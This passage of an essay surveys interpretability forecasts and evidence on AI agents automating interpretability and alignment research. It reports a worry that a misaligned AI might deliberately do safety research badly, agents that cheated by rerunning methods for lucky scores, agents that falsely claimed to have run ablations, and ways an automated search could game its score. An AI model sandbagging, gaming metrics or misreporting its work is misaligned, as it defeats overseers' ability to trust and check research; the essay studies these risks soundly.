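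Wiblin also suggested that if new models with new designs appeared every few months, researchers might understand each one only after its successor was in use. Nanda replied that interpretability is AI research too, so whatever speeds up building models should also speed up studying them. He was more worried that a misaligned AI system doing safety research might deliberately do it badly, which would be harder to notice where the work depends on judgement. He rated interpretability's dependence on judgement as medium, because it produces experimental results but people still have to interpret them.

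### What others expect

Others in the field have made forecasts since 2024, but about different goals. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well". When he entered the field four or five years earlier, he hoped to understand everything important in a model, though he already saw a good chance of failure. By 2025 he saw no realistic way to understand a model well enough to guarantee that it isn't deceptive. He described the change as going from a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a medium big deal. He gave no percentages, but his view of the ambitious goal fits Greenblatt's. He is optimistic about uses that don't require full understanding.

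Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sounds far more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he writes that he would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He compares this to an MRI scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

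Amodei could win his bet even if Greenblatt's estimates are right, because a scan can find a tumour without explaining how the body works. Their forecasts also cover different conditions. Amodei thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so AI could be doing the research for most of his 5–10 years, a period that Greenblatt's 5% excludes. Amodei has a commercial interest too, since he wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over its competitors.

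Goodfire, where Sharkey now works, depends even more directly on interpretability because that is its business. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) argues that models have learned orderly structures, such as the tree of life inside a model trained on genomes. It also points out that researchers can measure everything in a network and repeat any experiment, which biologists can't do with an animal, and that the field is small and young. These are good reasons to expect progress but weaker reasons to expect complete explanations, since a network that is easy to experiment on can still be complex. The essay gives no probability of success, and concedes that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can ultimately explain.

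Prediction markets add very little evidence. On Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, a play-money market that closes in 2055, the price was 33% in April 2026, and only eight people had traded. Under its rules, the problem is solved when researchers generally accept that they understand most of GPT-2's internal computations well enough to explain and predict its behaviour reliably. Because the question is about a percentage, the price is probably better read as the share of the work traders expect to be finished than as the chance of finishing it.

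An older market had a clearer resolution rule. In December 2022 Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in interpretability. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) resolved based on how many of them had existing work listed by the start of 2025. Twelve did when the market opened, and the final figure was 14%, or about 28. This counts problems with listed work, so the number solved could be lower, and there could be a lot of work that was never listed.

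### Automating the labels

AI already does most of the interpretability labour. With the open labelling method described earlier, a million labels cost about $200. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and labelling a billion features would cost about $200,000. Checking those labels would cost about $6 million with the detection score, or $36–187 million with simulation. A large AI company could afford any of these sums.

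The cost rises much faster with dictionary size if every label has to be precise. By an earlier calculation, a million-feature dictionary needs a false-positive rate of about 0.0005%, and confirming this for one label takes about 600,000 examples. At an assumed price of one dollar per million judgements, confirming all the labels would cost $600,000. A billion-feature dictionary has a thousand times as many labels, and each label's false-positive rate must be a thousand times lower to keep the number of false activations the same. Confirming each label therefore takes a thousand times as many examples, and the total cost grows a millionfold, to $600 billion.

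Greenblatt's test avoids most of this, because it measures the total damage to the model without certifying each label. Predicting a billion features at 10,000 tokens takes ten trillion judgements, or $10 million at the same price. Current labels therefore fall short of the threshold for reasons other than money, and buying more labels as imprecise as those Paulo and Belrose tested would not help.

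### Can agents find better methods?

Evidence on whether AI can automate the research is newer and much more mixed. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) called the field a "dream problem" for agents, which are language models that can run code, carry out experiments and decide what to do next. Tan's reasons were that most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and that researchers can test many claims by changing the model and watching what happens.

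SAE research suits AI agents particularly well. One researcher estimated that training six small SAEs on Gemma 2 2B costs a dollar, so an agent could try thousands of ideas for the price of a single processor. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher gave Claude a benchmark of artificial activations whose true features are known and left it to work overnight. SAEs were scored by F1, which combines the share of detected features that are present with the share of present features that are detected. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 by morning, and to 0.97 within another day with occasional human advice. Claude had found a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2010, turned it into an encoder, and combined it with the nested design of Matryoshka SAEs.

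According to a comment under the post, someone else's agents reached 0.989 on the same task with a different method. Both results are impressive, but the researcher suspected that Claude had tuned its solution to this artificial model, and advised against assuming that it would improve SAEs on real models. One reason for doubt is that the gain came partly from a better encoder, and a better encoder made little difference when Engels and colleagues tried one on real SAEs.

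Agents are also fairly good at using SAEs that already exist. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and asked them to find the feature, out of 131,072, that best represents it in Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote their own test passages and saw which features were active. The researchers compared each choice with a feature chosen by experts.

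| Measure | Best agent | Experts' feature |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature is active on the concept, compared with other features | 75 | 100 |
| How well it separates the concept from similar texts | 93 | 99 |
| How much strengthening it moves the model's output towards the concept | 31 | 58 |
| Overall | 66 | 86 |

A different agent scored best on each of the three measures. The agents designed sensible comparisons but often misread the results. The experts' lead on the third measure may be partly due to selection, since some of their features came from a public list of features chosen because they change a model's output. Agents with higher general ability tended to score better, so the experts' lead may shrink as models improve.

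*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the bet, explaining attention heads and MLPs. It used six tasks for which researchers had already identified the relevant components and published explanations. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 ran about 14 experiments per component and wrote an explanation, and another model judged whether it agreed with the published one. The agent did fairly well, but no better than a language model that saw a fixed set of results and answered in one step.

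Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the comparison. Claude seemed to have memorised the published answer for at least one task, and could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that learns to imitate such explanations would pass the test and repeat their mistakes. Greenblatt's measure avoids this problem because it compares an explanation with the model, not with another explanation.

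Agents also seem to get little from existing interpretability tools. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current mechanistic tools gave agents no clear gains. These tools include activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Agents can often investigate a model by talking to it.

### Where agents succeed and where they fail

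Two studies from the summer of 2026 show how much depends on the type of problem. Neither is about SAEs. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. The work came from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, and the agents used its model Claude Opus 4.8. For each behaviour, the process was as follows:

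1. Four agents surveyed the research literature.
2. Five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the model.
3. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly fallen.
4. The agents posted their results on a shared forum, read each other's, and tried again.

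The leading method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat these ideas on all seven behaviours they covered. According to Anthropic, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement on deception, and the people's ideas achieved 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

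The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents did just as well without a human idea to start from, which suggests they didn't need people to set the direction for this kind of problem. They mostly refined published work. On flattery, 98% of their methods followed the same published approach.

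In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a much less defined task. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

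The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken processors, ran hundreds of experiments and made no serious attempt to cheat. But they lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and neither used even half its budget. In the agents' own review process, other AI systems reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and kept the same basic design.

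One of the two questions is quite close to interpretability. The agent had to detect when a model for tables of data was receiving an unfamiliar kind of input. It tried six statistics, including some based on the model's internal numbers, and concluded that such signals give no advantage. The author who reviewed its work called that conclusion a huge leap. A researcher who gives up on a whole class of methods after six failures is unlikely to find the right way to break a language model into parts.

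Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the answers. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

The two studies suggest that automation will affect the SAE bet sooner than the wider goal. The bet is about mild tweaks, and agents can produce thousands of these when they have a score to improve. If a small change to SAEs could reach 75%, a large automated search would have a good chance of finding it, and a failed search would be stronger evidence for Greenblatt than anything people have done by hand. Full success probably needs a new idea about which parts to explain, and agents have shown much less ability to come up with such ideas.

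### A score that agents can raise

The amount of training compute an explanation recovers would be a good target for such a search. A program can calculate it without a person judging whether the explanation is interesting. For a small model with copies saved during training, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the calculation doesn't require fitting a scaling curve. A high result is also less likely to occur by accident than a high labelling score, which features of a random network can get.

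However, picking the method with the highest score favors methods that score well for reasons other than quality, including luck. If 150 methods are equally good and each measurement has a random error of about three percentage points, the best result will be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues caught agents exploiting luck deliberately. Of the 1,601 methods the agents tried, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those an agent reran the same method hoping for a higher score. Measuring the winning method once more on new text removes the advantage gained from luck.

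The requirement that people understand the explanations is harder to protect, because the score doesn't include it. An automated search has at least three ways round it:

- The explanations could be in a private code, like the descriptions in which "dogs" stood for recipes.
- The predictor could do the work. Greenblatt's test lets it read the input text, so a strong language model might predict many activations from its own knowledge and use the labels as little more than hints.
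- The explanations could be accurate but unreadable, for example because every label lists thousands of exceptions.

*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows how naturally this happens. Singh and colleagues had agents design statistical models that predict well and that a language model can understand. They measured understanding by testing whether a language model could read a printed version of the statistical model and answer questions about its behaviour. The agents improved both scores. Singh and colleagues wanted tools for AI systems to read, so they succeeded, but the bet requires explanations that people can understand.

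Some simple rules would make the search safer. The judges could limit the number of words per label and test each set of labels with a predictor from a different company, which would be less likely to share a private code. They could also shuffle the labels between features and subtract the score the predictor still gets. If the true labels recover 60% of the compute and the shuffled ones 45%, most of the score does not depend on which label goes with which feature. People would also have to make some of the predictions, on features chosen at random, because only this tests human understanding directly.

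Researchers would also need to check the agents' reports. Chenhao Tan found agents that claimed to have removed parts of a model to test an idea when their code had not done so. He argued that by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, including Tan, 2026) describes an automated reviewer that reads the code and data as well as the paper. The reviewer agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems they had missed. Newer systems such as *Mechanist* (2026) include a similar step, using separate agents to propose, run and verify interpretability experiments. A reviewer with 80% agreement is useful for catching careless work, but its approval would not settle a claim to have explained most of a model.

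### What has changed since April 2024

Greenblatt assumed that AI would at some point massively speed up the research, and treated the periods before and after separately. By late 2026 the speed-up has begun, but unevenly. Nanda said in 2025 that his newest group of trainees was notably more productive, probably because of language models, and that these models might already be helping interpretability more than frontier model development. A year later, agents could do nearly all the engineering in a research project and still fail to answer its question. Whether the first period is over depends on what was holding the research back, and it isn't over if the field mainly lacks ideas.

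The overall estimate also falls as time passes without full success. Suppose the first period runs for four years from April 2024 and its 5% is spread evenly over those years. Two and a half years have passed without full success, which removes about three of the ten percentage points. The 10% then falls to about 7%, most of which depends on research that AI speeds up. This update accounts only for elapsed time and leaves out what researchers have learned about the methods since April 2024.

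Greenblatt's worry that people thought the field was further along than it was applies less now, because Nanda's team has changed direction and the people who still pursue complete understanding are open about how far they have to go. The size of the field is also uncertain. Greenblatt called it massive in 2024, but a year later Goodfire guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time. If that is roughly right, AI agents could increase the amount of research many times over, even if each one is much worse than a person at choosing what to try.

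The assumption behind his footnote has held up best. AI systems can already write and test millions of labels, so a method would no longer be impractical just because it needed an enormous amount of explaining. So far, this automation has mostly made it easier to find out that the explanations are not accurate enough. It has done less to improve them, though in 2024 it was reasonable to hope that it would.
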